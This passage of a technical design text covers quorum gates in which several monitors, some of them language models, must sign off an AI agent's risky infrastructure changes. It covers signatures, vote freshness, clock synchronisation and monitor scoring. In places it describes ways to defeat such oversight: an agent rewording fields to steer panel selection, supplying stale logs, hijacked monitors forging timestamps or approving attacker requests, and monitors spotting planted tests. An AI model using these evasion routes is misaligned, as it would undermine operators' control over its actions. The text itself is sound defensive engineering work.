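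A list of separate signatures is the best choice for seven monitors. The operator needs the signers' names to score monitors, suspend them or apply vetoes, and the few hundred bytes that a more compact certificate would save are trivial next to the resources needed to run a language model. Size matters more when a leader has to send each certificate to every member of a large network. *Soteria* (2020), a blockchain design, reports that attaching n − f separate signatures requires on the order of n² communication, but notes that threshold signatures need more computation.

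Aggregation also allows an attack that lists don't. With BLS, the gate can check several signatures on the same message against the sum of the signers' public keys. An attacker who knows four honest monitors' public keys, X₁ to X₄, picks a private key x and registers the public key xP − (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄), where P is a fixed public value. The five public keys then sum to xP, so the attacker's signature alone passes as a joint signature of all five monitors. *Beyond the Whitepaper* (Wong, Kolegov and Mikushin, 2024), a collection of lessons from security audits of Byzantine protocols, describes a misuse of BLS that would let two colluding validators forge any certificate in this way. Requiring each monitor to prove it knows its private key prevents the attack.

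Some systems avoid signatures. Castro and Liskov (2002), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, used message authentication codes, which are short tags computed with a secret that the sender and receiver share. These are much faster than signatures, and a file server built this way ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than ordinary unreplicated ones. The receiver also knows the secret and could have made the tag itself, so although a gate can rely on such a vote, an investigator cannot later use it to prove what a monitor decided.

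### Hiding votes until everyone has voted

A monitor that sees four approvals before it votes may copy them. Its vote then adds nothing to the check, although the certificate looks the same. A commit-and-reveal scheme prevents this by splitting the vote into two steps.

Each monitor first chooses a long random number and publishes a commitment, which is a signed hash of that number, its verdict, its identity, the request and the round. Once the gate has at least five commitments, or the deadline has passed, it closes the list and announces the closure. The monitors then reveal their votes and random numbers, and the gate recomputes each hash and discards any vote whose hash doesn't match the commitment.

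The random number is necessary because there are only two or three possible verdicts. Without it, another monitor could hash each verdict and see which result matched the published hash. Including the monitor's identity in the hash stops a monitor from republishing another monitor's hash and later copying the disclosure.

Having monitors commit to their votes before disclosing them adds an exchange of messages and a second point at which monitors can fail. A hostile monitor can commit, read the first disclosures and then refuse to disclose its own vote. The gate treats that as a missing vote, so it counts towards f. Monitors that agree on a verdict beforehand can still commit to it together, and two copies of the same model can make the same mistake without communicating. The measured benefit therefore depends on how much copying there was to prevent, and it is relevant to how monitors should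 be scored.

Isolating monitors can keep them from seeing each other's votes before they cast their own, much as commit and reveal does. He and Yu run each validator in a sandbox without ordinary network access, so it cannot see the other votes unless the control plane leaks them. If the operator trusts the control plane, commit and reveal adds little. It is more useful when monitors belong to different organisations and exchange votes over a shared channel.

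### Semantic Quorum Assurance

The design by He and Yu, published in June 2026, covers changes to cloud infrastructure from request to execution. Each validator signs a record with eight fields: its verdict, a confidence score, a reference to its reasons, digests of the action and the evidence, a counter for the state of the system, its identity and its role. The counter increases whenever the system changes, so an approval for an earlier state is no longer valid. The design keeps separate counters for separate groups of resources because, with a single counter, every change would invalidate all other pending approvals.

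The record contains no time and no policy digest. The certificate names the policy version, but the validators' signatures don't cover it. If an operator changes the policy while the counter stays the same, the signatures alone cannot show which version the validators applied. The source of the confidence score is also unclear. He and Yu write that the control plane calculates it from past performance, but the validator signs it, and they also discuss a compromised validator inflating it.

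The control plane first estimates how much damage the change could do:

R = 1 − (1 − R₀)(1 − ηU), where R₀ = max(B × P, γI, λD)

B is the share of the infrastructure affected, P the level of privilege required, I irreversibility, D the sensitivity of the data and U the uncertainty in the evidence. All run from 0 to 1, and the operator sets the weights γ, λ and η. Because the formula takes the maximum, an irreversible deletion scores high even if the data are not sensitive. Suppose the public firewall rule has B = 0.8 and P = 0.9, and the other two terms are smaller. Then R₀ is 0.72, and with U = 0.5 and η = 0.4, R is about 0.78.

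A higher R requires more approval and a more varied panel. The control plane ranks eligible validators by their authority in the subject, how much diversity they add and whether they fill a required role, such as security auditor. It adds them one at a time and skips any candidate whose past errors correlate too strongly with those of a validator already chosen. It breaks any remaining ties using a hash of the request and the counter. The gate can repeat the selection, so a compromised collector cannot substitute a more favourable panel. But an agent that knows the registry could reword a harmless field until the ties break in its favour. Wong and colleagues describe a similar weakness in blockchains that choose leaders using hashes that participants can influence.

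To pass, a change needs approving validators whose weights, each multiplied by that validator's confidence, add up to at least a threshold that rises with R. A validator in a critical role can veto the change if it rejects with enough confidence. The gate then checks the panel, the signatures, the digests, the counter and the approval rule. It also confirms that no administrative freeze is in force and that the requester has permission to act.

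He and Yu built the 500 scenarios for their trial from templates. Of these, 310 were safe, 150 unsafe and 40 ambiguous. They used 100 to calibrate the system and 400 to test it. They ran each of the 120 unsafe test scenarios five times, for a total of 600 unsafe trials.

| Set-up | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One reviewer | 18.5% | 8.7% |
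| Panel from one model family | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full design | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Full design without diversity rules | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Full design with generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |
| Full design without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Full design without confidence weights | 2.1% | 5.8% |

The 0.3% corresponds to about two wrong approvals in 600 trials. The comparison with 18.5% overstates the panel's advantage, because the single reviewer was checking a change it had proposed itself. A separate reviewer with a strong model and a specialised role would have been a fairer baseline, but the trial didn't include one. The panel from one family did no better than the lone reviewer, but all its members used a compact, fast model, so a weaker model may partly explain its poor result. He and Yu don't explain why generic roles did more harm than dropping the diversity rules, though panels selected without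 those rules may still have been mixed.

The median delay rose with risk, from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, and so did the average cost, from $0.0048 to $0.08 per check. Much of the difference comes from panel size. Of the 400 test requests, 164 went to two validators, 147 to four and 89 to seven. A panel of two cannot tolerate any Byzantine fault under the n ≥ 3f + 1 rule, and the weighted threshold doesn't by itself guarantee the overlap between certificates that the rule depends on.

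When He and Yu simulated stronger links between validators' errors, unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% with independent errors to 8.4% with fully correlated ones. They also created the scenarios and labels themselves, and they both work at OpenKedge.io, whose framework the design extends. The trial is reasonable evidence that varied, specialised reviewers catch more mistakes, but not that the design resists attack, because they report no trial with hostile validators or with malicious instructions hidden in the evidence.

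### EP-QUORUM: the same problem with human approvers

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) specifies how several people can jointly approve an AI agent's action. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and is not an IETF standard. The latest version as of October 2026 was version 04, dated 6 September 2026.

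Each approver signs on their own device, and the signed data include digests of the action and the policy. The policy lists who may approve, how many must do so and whether they must follow a set order. Before the action runs, the executor makes these checks in sequence and refuses at the first failure:

1. The policy is well formed.
2. Every signature is valid.
3. Every signature refers to this exact action.
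4. Every approver appears on the list in the stated role.
5. The approvers are different people, and none of them initiated the action. This is the default setting.
6. Their keys are different, even if their names are.
7. There are enough approvals.
8. If the policy sets an order, the approvers match it and the stated times increase.
9. If the policy requires a signing chain, every link is correct.
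10. All approvals fall within a set period of the first, 15 minutes by default.

The sixth check catches a device key that someone has enrolled under two names. The second check is stricter than the pseudocode above, because one invalid signature makes the whole set fail. EP-QUORUM compensates by screening each approval before adding it to the record, and the executor repeats all the checks so that it doesn't rely on whoever did the screening. The rules don't derive the number of approvals from an assumed number of hostile approvers, so a policy that requires two people's approval fails if those two collude.

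Version 04 repairs the ninth check. The chain is supposed to show that the second approver signed after the first. In earlier versions, the second approver's data contained a digest of the data the first approver would sign, but not of the first approver's signature, so anyone could prepare all the data in advance, collect the signatures in reverse order and present them as if the order had been correct.

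In the new version, the second approver signs a digest of the first approver's complete approval, including the signature. That digest cannot exist until the first approver has signed, and it no longer matches if the first signature is replaced, even with another valid one. Relabelling an old chain does not upgrade it, so the approvers must sign again. Schrock does not claim a formal proof of the new construction. Verifiers in three programming languages agree on the test cases, but one team wrote all the verifiers, and Schrock treats the result only as a consistency check.

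For high-value actions, Schrock recommends showing each approver the earlier decisions, which is the opposite of commit and reveal. This makes more sense for a hierarchy in which an inspector reviews what an official has approved than for a panel whose value depends on separate judgements. A designer could combine the two approaches by letting the monitors vote in secret and then showing all their reasons to the person who makes the final decision.

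### Errors that auditors have found

The protocols have proofs, but their implementations often differ from the published versions. Several bugs that Wong and colleagues describe would be just as harmful in a gate.

One program stored incoming votes before it checked their signatures. An attacker could send a message in another validator's name, with an invalid signature and a round number far in the future. The program rejected the signature but kept the round number, then discarded that validator's real votes until the network reached that round. Doing this to enough validators would halt the network.

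Programs use the shortcut q = 2f + 1 even when n is not exactly 3f + 1. In an example from Wong and colleagues, with 105 validators and f = 34, the shortcut gives 69 votes, one fewer than the safe minimum. Two groups of 69 may share only 33 members, all of whom could be faulty.

Programs can also make errors when they prepare data for hashing. If a program joins the fields of a payment without separators, an amount of 100 with a fee of 15 produces the same text as an amount of 1001 with a fee of 5, so one signature covers both payments. Wong and colleagues found a bug of this kind in a cryptocurrency application. It let validators lie to others about the contents of a block they had agreed on. A gate would have the same problem if "server 1, port 22" and "server 12, port 2" produced the same digest. Fixed field lengths or an unambiguous format prevent this.

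Programs may fail to check that each signer belongs to the current group and appears only once. Others are written as if each decision had only one possible certificate. If six monitors approve, any five of their votes form a valid certificate, so two copies of the gate can hold different certificates for the same decision. The copies should compare the decisions, not the certificate files.

Some of these mistakes are easy to prevent by design. In some programming languages, developers can define unchecked and checked votes as separate types, so code that counts an unchecked vote won't compile. Wong and colleagues also describe a test method called Twins, which runs two copies of a validator under one identity. The copies don't coordinate, so they contradict each other without anyone writing a hostile version. The same test would suit a monitor panel, especially one whose models may change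 their answers after a restart.

### What a valid certificate leaves open

A correctly checked certificate shows only that enough registered keys signed the same verdict on the same data. The verdict may be wrong, and the evidence may have been false before anyone computed its digest. The gate also can't determine from a signature whether the monitor examined the request carefully or whether one attacker controls several keys. Schrock adds that a complete set of approvals doesn't prove that the action ran, or that nobody has already used the approval.

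The times in the votes are also only claims. A monitor that is hostile or has a slow clock can sign a vote with the wrong time in it, and the signature will still be valid.

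## Deciding when a vote is too old

A monitor may correctly approve a firewall change at noon, but the change may be dangerous five minutes later because another agent has loaded customer records into the database. The vote's signature is still valid, so the gate's freshness window must be short enough to exclude such votes but long enough to allow for slow messages and unsynchronized clocks.

### Deriving the window

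Let d be the longest time an honest vote takes to reach the gate after the monitor stamps it, and let ε again be the largest difference between two working clocks. The gate calculates a vote's apparent age by subtracting the stamp from its own clock time. If the monitor's clock is ε behind the gate's, a vote that took the full d appears to be d + ε old. The gate must accept that vote, so the window must be at least d + ε.

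If the monitor's clock is instead ε ahead, its votes look ε younger than they are. A vote that someone held back for d + 2ε then has an apparent age of d + ε and still passes, so d + 2ε is the greatest true age at which an honestly dated vote can pass. A vote from the same monitor that arrives almost at once has a stamp nearly ε in the future, so the gate must accept stamps up to ε ahead of its own clock and should refuse any later ones.

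With d = 400 ms and ε = 50 ms, the window is 450 ms and the greatest true age is 500 ms. If a monitor is a language model that needs several seconds to read the logs, d might be 5 s, which gives a window of 5.05 s and a greatest true age of 5.1 s. Skew accounts for a fifth of the greatest true age in the first case but only 2% in the second. A designer whose monitors are mostly language models should therefore measure the models' response times before paying for better clocks.

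Designers can easily forget to limit how far in the future a vote may be dated. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40093* (2026) describes a similar flaw in the Nimiq blockchain's software, which checked that a block was not dated before its predecessor but did not limit how far ahead it could be dated. A malicious validator could date blocks far in the future and so inflate the money supply beyond its schedule. If a gate had the same flaw, a vote dated a week ahead would still count as fresh a week later.

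### Which moment the stamp should record

Suppose a family A model receives the logs at 12:00:00.0, signs its approval at 12:00:04.8, and the vote arrives at 12:00:05.0. If the stamp records the time of signing, the vote appears to be 0.2 s old, although the approval is based on evidence that is 5 s old. If the model's provider had queued the logs for a minute before processing them, the vote would still appear to be 0.2 s old. The stamp should therefore record when the evidence was current, and d should run from that time.

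The gate sends the same files to every monitor, so it can write the evidence time into the request and have the monitors sign it. In the running example, though, the agent supplies the logs and could supply yesterday's. To prevent this, the gate can fetch the logs directly from the database host or require the host to sign and date them.

A vote also ages while the gate waits for the others. If the rule engine returns its vote in 20 ms and the fifth vote arrives after 4 s, the rule engine's evidence is 4 s old when the gate acts. The gate should check every vote's age when it decides, as the pseudocode in the previous section does, so d must be at least as long as the longest time the gate will wait for a vote.

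A vote's age is only a rough guide to whether the evidence behind it still holds. A freshness window works best alongside a state counter like He and Yu's, because the window covers changes that no counter registers, such as a surge in traffic.

### When the monitor's own time is untrustworthy

A hijacked family C model can examine the evidence at noon, wait ten minutes and sign a vote stamped 12:10. The signature is valid and the vote appears recent, so the gate cannot detect the false stamp. The window does stop a collector that stores an honest vote and delivers it later, because changing the stamp would invalidate the signature.

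A hostile monitor gains little in the vote itself by falsifying a timestamp, since it could sign any verdict at any time and f, the number of faulty monitors the vote can tolerate, already allows for it. False timestamps do more damage when something else, such as a permission's expiry date, depends on them. Three remedies reduce the gate's reliance on timestamps.

To limit how old a vote can be, the gate sends an unpredictable number with each request, and the monitor must include it in the signed vote. If the gate sends the number at 10.0 s and receives the vote at 14.2 s, both on its own clock, the monitor signed the vote at most 4.2 s before it arrived. This doesn't depend on the monitor's clock, and the gate's clock only has to measure a few seconds. An error of 50 parts per million over 4.2 s is about 0.2 ms. The measured time includes the request's trip to the monitor, so it slightly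 overstates the signature's age. A hostile monitor can still sign a recent vote without reading the logs.

The round number already in each vote excludes votes from earlier attempts, but it doesn't limit a vote's age within a round. If a round stays open for an hour, a vote from its first second still carries the right number. Round numbers are also predictable, so a monitor that can guess the request could sign a vote for round 58 while round 57 is still open. Adding a random part to the number prevents this, and closing each round at a deadline on the gate's clock limits how old a vote can be. For a single gate, this combination is the simplest choice and depends least on other clocks.

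When a certificate has five votes, the gate sorts their time stamps and takes the third, which is the median. If two monitors lie and give late times, the median is the latest of the three correct stamps. If both give early times, it is the earliest. In every case, the median is within the range of the correct stamps. Cosmos Labs' *BFT Time* applies the same rule to validators with unequal voting power. In its example, the median is 98 when an honest validator with 27 votes reports 98 and two faulty validators, with ten votes each, report 500 and 1,000.

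The median gives the whole certificate a time, but individual votes in it may still be old. It also fails if three of the five clocks are wrong, even if nobody is hostile. *Proposer-Based Timestamps (PBTS)*, from Tendermint's documentation for an earlier version of the same blockchain software, describes this problem and adds that whoever assembles the certificate can choose which votes to include. Suppose the five honest monitors in the running example stamp their votes at 0.1, 0.9, 1.5, 3.0 and 4.8 s. A hostile collector working with two lying monitors can make the median 4.8 s by picking the three latest honest votes and two false late ones, or 0.1 s by picking the three earliest honest votes and two false early ones.

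Implementation errors can remove even that protection. GitLab's *GHSA-c32p-wcqj-j677* (2026) reports a critical flaw that affected all versions of the software. The code that checked signatures was inconsistent with the code that calculated the time, which broke the guarantee that a faulty validator cannot push the time forward at will. A gate should calculate the median only from votes that have passed every other check.

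### Where clocks must still agree

A random number helps the gate that issued it check a vote's age. If a second copy of the gate has to check the vote, it needs the time when the first copy issued the number, which comes from the first copy's clock. The two copies must then either keep their clocks synchronised or contact each other for every decision.

An investigator who checks a certificate months later has a similar problem, because they may want to establish whether the monitors voted before or after an alarm in another company's logs. Tendermint's *PBTS* distinguishes precision, which is how closely the clocks agree with one another, from accuracy, which is how closely they agree with real time. Seven monitors whose clocks are all an hour slow can run a precise vote, but their timestamps will mislead the investigator.

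Permissions that expire also depend on synchronised clocks. Suppose the gate lets one deployment tool change the firewall until 14:10:00.000 and gives a second tool exclusive use from then on. With ε = 50 ms, the first tool's clock may be 50 ms behind the gate's. If the tool then worked until its own clock showed 14:10:00.000, the gate's clock would already show 14:10:00.050, and both tools could be changing the firewall at once. Because the clock's actual error is unknown, the first tool must always stop at 14:09:59.950 on its own clock, even though this is 100 ms early by the gate's clock if the tool's clock is 50 ms fast. A change that takes 3 s to apply must start by 14:09:56.950 on the tool's clock.

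The gate can wait instead, since only one of the two margins is needed. Google's database Spanner treats the current time as a range from the earliest to the latest possible value, and it waits until a transaction's timestamp has certainly passed before making the result visible. Under the same rule, the gate would wait until its clock showed 14:10:00.050 before telling the second tool to start.

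A permission can also last for a fixed duration, which the tool counts from when it sent its request. The two clocks then don't have to show the same time, but they must run at nearly the same speed.

### Where ε comes from

Two clocks disagree because they run at slightly different speeds and because nobody can read a distant clock exactly. If each clock can gain or lose 50 parts per million, then over ten minutes one can gain 30 ms while the other loses 30 ms, which adds 60 ms to the difference between them. A tool with a ten-minute permission should therefore stop 60 ms early.

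Drift also limits how long an operator can leave clocks uncorrected. Clocks that stay close to real time also stay close to one another, as notes from the University of Washington explain. If each clock is within 10 ms of real time just after a correction, two of them differ by at most 20 ms. Keeping ε at 50 ms leaves only 30 ms for drift, so the operator must correct the clocks every five minutes. With corrections every ten minutes, ε would be 80 ms.

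Uncertain message delays limit how accurately one monitor can read another's clock. Suppose a message between two monitors takes between 30 and 70 ms, or 50 ms plus or minus u = 20 ms. In one case, messages take 70 ms in one direction and 30 ms in the other. In a second case, the delays are swapped and one clock is set 40 ms differently. Both monitors record the same readings in the two cases, so any method must make the same correction in both, which leaves an error of at least 20 ms in one of them.

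Lundelius (1984) proves in the thesis *Synchronizing Clocks in a Distributed System* that no method can guarantee to synchronise n clocks more closely than 2u(1 − 1/n), even if all the clocks run perfectly and none is faulty. For seven clocks and u = 20 ms, the limit is about 34 ms. The thesis also gives a method that works with drift and with faulty clocks, as long as fewer than a third are faulty. Each clock discards the f highest and f lowest readings and moves towards the midpoint of the rest. This keeps working clocks within about 4u of one another, or 80 ms here, so an operator who wanted ε = 50 ms from this method would need more predictable delays.

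Dolev, Halpern and Strong proved the restriction to fewer than a third in *On the Possibility and Impossibility of Achieving Clock Synchronization*, using three clocks, one of them faulty, that exchange unsigned messages. The faulty clock presents itself to an honest one as running fast. The honest clock cannot determine whether this neighbour or the third clock is faulty, so it has to keep up. By building on such claims, the faulty clock can drive the honest one beyond any fixed multiple of real time. With signatures, synchronisation is possible for any number of faulty clocks, provided the working ones can still reach one another. They also found that limiting how fast a faulty machine can send messages removes the need for signatures.

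Most operators will set each monitor's clock from outside servers through the Network Time Protocol (NTP), rather than synchronise monitors with one another. The monitor records when it sent its query and when the reply arrived, and the reply contains the times at which the server received the query and sent the reply. From these four times the monitor estimates the difference between the clocks, assuming that the query and the reply took equally long to travel. If they took 80 ms in total, the estimate can be wrong by up to 40 ms.

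An attacker on the network can forge plain NTP replies. The authenticated form, Network Time Security, lets the client verify that a reply came from the right server and that nobody altered it. The attacker can still delay messages in one direction, which shifts the client's estimate of the time. The client should therefore discard replies that took unusually long.

Authentication also doesn't help if the server itself gives the wrong time. In the Roughtime protocol, each server signs its reply together with a random number from the client. The client queries several servers in turn and derives each new number from the previous reply. If the servers' times contradict one another, the client has signed proof. Roughtime aims for accuracy to within seconds, so it can expose a clock that is an hour wrong but cannot provide an ε of 50 ms.

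### How CometBFT uses the same window

CometBFT, the software whose median rule appears above, runs many public blockchains. It also has a second method of dating blocks, which CometBFT's *Proposer-Based Timestamp (PBTS)* describes. The validator that proposes a block stamps it from its own clock. Every other validator votes for the block only if the stamp is close enough to the time at which it received the proposal:

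stamp − Precision ≤ local time ≤ stamp + MessageDelay + Precision

This is the window derived above, with Precision in place of ε and MessageDelay in place of d. One proposer dates the block and many validators check the date, whereas in the running example many monitors date their votes and one gate checks the dates. CometBFT's *Proposer-Based Timestamps Runbook* uses a Precision of 500 ms and a MessageDelay of 3 s as examples, which give a window of 3.5 s and a greatest true age of 4 s. The documentation recommends a Precision of at least 500 ms because of leap seconds, the occasional one-second adjustments to official time.

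According to CometBFT, the median method tolerates fewer than one-third faulty validators, while proposer-based timestamps tolerate fewer than two-thirds. A block needs votes from more than two-thirds of the voting power, so at least one honest validator must have checked the timestamp. The higher limit applies only to the timestamp, and the vote as a whole still fails if a third or more of the validators are faulty.

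Validators check the stamp only when they first see a block. They skip the check if a later round proposes the same block again because it already had enough votes. A gate that runs as several copies needs a similar exception. When a new round repeats an earlier verdict because one copy may already have acted on it, the monitors must not discard the earlier certificate as stale.

If MessageDelay is too short for validators with more than a third of the voting power, no block can pass. CometBFT therefore increases it by 10% with each new round. For example, if the setting is 0.5 s but many proposals take 1 s to arrive, a block needs seven to eight extra rounds. A gate can also allow more time when it retries, but that time needs an upper limit because a longer window lets the gate act on older evidence. The gate should fetch new logs for each retry instead of extending the window to include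 the old ones.

The documentation is out of date where it strongly encourages new blockchains to adopt proposer-based stamps. Cosmos Labs' *release family*, the maintainer's list of supported versions, states that the company retracted the 1.x line, which introduced these stamps, and doesn't support it. The contents of the current specification, Cosmos Labs' *Consensus*, list only the median method. The window is still a useful worked example for designers, but they shouldn't plan to install this version of the software.

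### Choosing d from measurements

The gate can measure d without synchronised clocks by timing how long each monitor's vote takes to arrive after the gate sends its request. CometBFT suggests collecting such delays over time and choosing a high percentile, like the 99th or 99.9th.

Milošević, Cason and colleagues (2025), in *Message Size Matters*, measured delays in public clouds for three months and found that large messages were much slower and less predictable than small ones. The table gives their results in milliseconds for messages of 2 KB and 128 KB.

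| Route | 2 KB, 99.99th percentile | 2 KB, longest | 128 KB, 99.99th percentile | 128 KB, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one Amazon region | 5 | 11 | 120 | 180 |
| Between distant Amazon regions | 198 | 2,009 | 1,399 | 7,296 |
| Between distant DigitalOcean regions | 383 | 592 | 4,954 | 5,879 |
| Between Amazon and DigitalOcean | 1,114 | 4,626 | 5,976 | 6,558 |

A large message is split into many packets and is complete only when the slowest one arrives. This explains part of the difference, but a simulation of the effect predicted only about 8 ms for large messages within one region, compared with the measured 120 ms. Milošević and colleagues say they cannot fully explain the rest.

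A vote fits easily into 2 KB, but the logs that a monitor has to read may not. If the stamp dates the evidence, d has to cover the slower transfer of the logs as well as that of the vote, so simple network tests, which send tiny messages, would underestimate it. The table shows that d = 400 ms is enough for nearly all small messages within either company's network but not between the two. A panel with models from different suppliers is more like the last row, with the models' thinking time added. The panels that He and Yu tested took a median of up to 4.12 s, so even d = 5 s might exclude many honest votes.

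Some protocols need a much more cautious limit because a message that exceeds it can lead to contradictory decisions. Milošević and colleagues cite Sync HotStuff, which used a limit of 50 times the longest delay observed on a local network. Their own protocol, AlterBFT, reduces the risk by relying on the time limit only for messages of up to 4 KB, and it tolerates faults in just under half of the members. A gate that requires five of seven votes depends on timing only for liveness, so a limit set at a high percentile of observed delays is enough.

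### Too tight or too loose

Late votes from honest monitors count toward the same limit of n − q = 2 missing votes as crashed or hostile monitors do. The next table gives the share of requests that would fail to collect five votes in time, assuming that all working monitors agree on the verdict and are late independently of one another.

| Honest votes that arrive late | All seven monitors working | One silent | Two silent |
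|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 23% |
| 1% | 0.003% | 0.15% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | under 0.001% | 0.0015% | 0.5% |

Once two monitors have failed, a window that excludes 5% of honest votes sends nearly a quarter of requests to the person on call, even though it seems harmless while all the monitors work. The designer should therefore choose d assuming that f monitors are already silent, which here means the 99.9th percentile or higher. Real delays are also less independent than assumed in the table. If the two family A models use the same provider, one overload makes both late and uses up the whole allowance for faulty monitors.

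If the window is too long, the gate can act on evidence that no longer describes the system. The 900-second default in EP-QUORUM, which applies to times that the approvers' devices report, gives people time to respond, but a production database can change completely in 15 minutes. The operator should decide how old the evidence can be and still be a sound basis for action, then check that d + 2ε stays below that age. If a model needs 20 s and the evidence is reliable for only 10 s, no window can satisfy both, and the operator has to use a faster monitor or freeze the relevant part of the system during the vote.

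The gate doesn't have to wait for the slowest monitors before it acts, but it should still record their votes. *SoK*, a survey of research on Tendermint (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026), explains that a slow validator's vote may be missing from the next block and that the validator can lose rewards as a result. By default, CometBFT waits 1 s after each decision to collect late votes. In a test with 128 validators, the average block took 2.5 s, and this wait made up about 1 s of that. A gate can avoid the delay by acting on the fifth vote and accepting later ones only for the record, so that slow monitors can be told apart from silent ones before anyone considers a penalty.

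### Finding the clock that is wrong

Clock errors can go unnoticed because the rest of the system keeps working. In *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems*, Sharma, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a language model across a chain of machines and shifted one machine's timestamps. They found no contradictions in the records with shifts of up to 3 ms. At 5 ms, the records clearly began to show messages arriving before they were sent. The system's speed and answers hardly changed, so ordinary performance alarms would not have gone off.

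The threshold was this low because the machines were in one rack and messages took only a few milliseconds. Over longer distances, a larger error could go undetected. The experiment didn't include deliberate tampering, but automatic time services sometimes moved the machines' clocks more than 600 ms away from the reference, even after the team had corrected them by hand.

The effect of a 600 ms clock error would depend on the monitor's window. With a window of 450 ms, the gate would reject every vote from that monitor, whether its clock was fast or slow, and the operator would soon notice. With a window of 5.05 s and a slow clock, the gate would reject only votes that took more than 4.45 s, which would look like an overloaded provider. With the same window and a fast clock, the gate would accept votes up to 5.65 s old, and the error might go unnoticed.

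A vote should include the signature time as well as the evidence time, so that the gate can distinguish a wrong clock from a slow monitor. The gate can compare the signature time with its own record of when it sent the request and received the vote. Suppose the gate sends a request at 10.0 s and receives the vote at 14.0 s, but the signature time is 14.6 s. The monitor must have signed before 14.0 s on the gate's clock, so the monitor's clock is at least 0.6 s ahead. The gate can measure the difference to within 20 ms by sending a short test message that the monitor's host answers within 20 ms.

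These comparisons can also show that the gate's clock is wrong. If the gate's clock is right and at most two of the seven monitors are faulty, at most two monitor clocks can differ from it by more than ε. If three or more do, either the gate's clock is wrong or more monitor clocks have failed than the scheme allows. If all seven shift by the same amount at once, the gate's clock is the more likely cause, unless the monitors all get their time from one faulty server. The operator can find out which by comparing the gate's clock with an independent time source.

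CometBFT recommends a similar diagnosis for blockchains. If delays are much longer for blocks from a few proposers, those proposers' clocks are probably wrong. If delays are similar for all proposers and close to the sum of Precision and MessageDelay, those two settings are too tight. If a single validator rejects more and more blocks as untimely, its operator should check its clock. The time software on a healthy machine should report an error far below 100 ms.

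While the operator corrects the gate's clock, the gate should stop issuing permissions that expire at a stated time. It can keep running votes that rely on random numbers, as long as it measures their deadlines with a timer that isn't affected by clock resets.

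## Scoring monitors and letting old records fade

Because votes are signed, the gate can keep a record of how each monitor voted, including votes that arrived too late to count. A reputation score condenses that record into one number, which the operator can use to weight votes, choose panels or decide which monitor to investigate. To calculate the score, the operator needs a way to tell which votes were right.

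### What counts as a correct vote

The best evidence of whether a monitor voted correctly is what happened afterwards. If the gate opens the firewall and an intruder copies the database, every monitor that approved the change was wrong. But such evidence can take months to arrive, and it mostly concerns approved changes, because a blocked change never runs. The operator therefore seldom learns from outcomes that a monitor is blocking harmless repairs. Having a person review a random sample of rejected requests partly fills this gap.

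The operator can also plant test cases with known answers. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, use such tests on a registry that decides which AI agents may contact one another. An auditor with an ordinary account tries to register a user with invalid credentials, tries to reach an agent it has just revoked, and creates pairs of agents whose rules either allow or forbid contact. If the registry misbehaves on a share p of requests and the auditor makes m checks every t seconds, the expected time until a check exposes it is

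t / (1 − (1 − p)^m)

With p = 0.3 and three effective checks every 15 seconds, this gives 23 seconds. Laws and colleagues report that the number of detections in a one-minute trial matched their prediction, although they predicted only about 3.6. The system kept about 85% of its normal throughput when audits made up a quarter of the load.

In the running example, the gate would privately mark each planted request and never carry it out, even with five approvals. If a monitor wrongly approves 5% of unsafe requests, the operator must plant 59 of them to have a 95% chance of catching the monitor at least once.

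The calculation assumes that the audited component cannot distinguish a test from an ordinary request. Laws and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors use the same software as everyone else and vary their timing. Even so, planted cases would probably miss the hijacked family C model, which approves what the attacker needs and judges everything else correctly. A language model may also detect a test if the ticket names a customer who doesn't exist.

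Agreement with the majority is the easiest measure to obtain because it is available immediately for every vote. If seven monitors are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 97% of the time, so its verdict is a fair substitute for the truth. The measure fails when most monitors make the same mistake. Suppose all five language models misread a ticket and approve a harmful change, while the rule engine and the statistical detector reject it. Scoring by agreement raises the language models' scores and lowers those of the other two monitors. If similar requests keep coming, the only two monitors that could stop them gradually lose their influence on the vote.

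Nugroho, Isnanto and Bayuaji (2025), in *Intelligent Adaptive Federated Byzantine Agreement for Robust Blockchain Consensus*, score blockchain validators by comparing their recent votes with the network's final results. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, scores AI agents that review contributions to a shared knowledge base the same way, but corrects the scores when the group later retracts an item it had accepted, heavily penalising every agent that approved it. Johnson acknowledges that the case for such scores is circular, since they favour honest agents only if honest agents already hold most of the voting weight. An operator should treat disagreement with the majority as a reason to look at a monitor more closely, and base the monitor's score on outcomes and planted cases.

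A single accuracy score can mislead. If 95% of requests are safe, a monitor that approves everything scores 0.95. The operator should keep separate scores for safe and unsafe requests. Planting unsafe test requests is often the only way to get enough of them to score.

### Two rules for updating a score

The Beta rule, which Jøsang and Ismail introduced in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002), keeps two counts for each monitor, α and β. In Johnson's version both start at 1. A correct vote adds 1 to α, a wrong vote adds 1 to β, and the monitor's score is α/(α + β).

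A monitor with 95 correct votes and 5 wrong ones has a score of 96/102, or 0.94. A newcomer with 15 correct votes and none wrong has 16/17, which is also 0.94. The newcomer's score is less certain because it is based on fewer votes. Its standard deviation is about 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the first monitor.

The Beta model assumes that a participant's chance of success never changes (ElSalamouny et al., 2009), but a hosted language model can change overnight when its supplier updates it. If a monitor with 950 correct votes and 50 wrong ones starts getting every vote wrong, its score won't fall below 0.5 until it has cast another 901 wrong votes.

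Decay makes old evidence count for less. Johnson multiplies both counts by e^(−0.01) for each round since the monitor was last active, which halves them in about 69 rounds. Counts of 96 and 6 become 48 and 3. The score stays at 0.94, but its standard deviation rises from 0.023 to 0.033, and new votes move it twice as far. After 460 idle rounds, only 1% of the evidence remains, and a single wrong vote would take the score from 0.94 to 0.48. If that is too sensitive, a designer can decay only the evidence and keep the two starting counts, so that an idle monitor's score drifts back towards 0.5. Johnson did not test other rates and does not claim that 0.01 is the best.

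The moving average is simpler and keeps only the score r:

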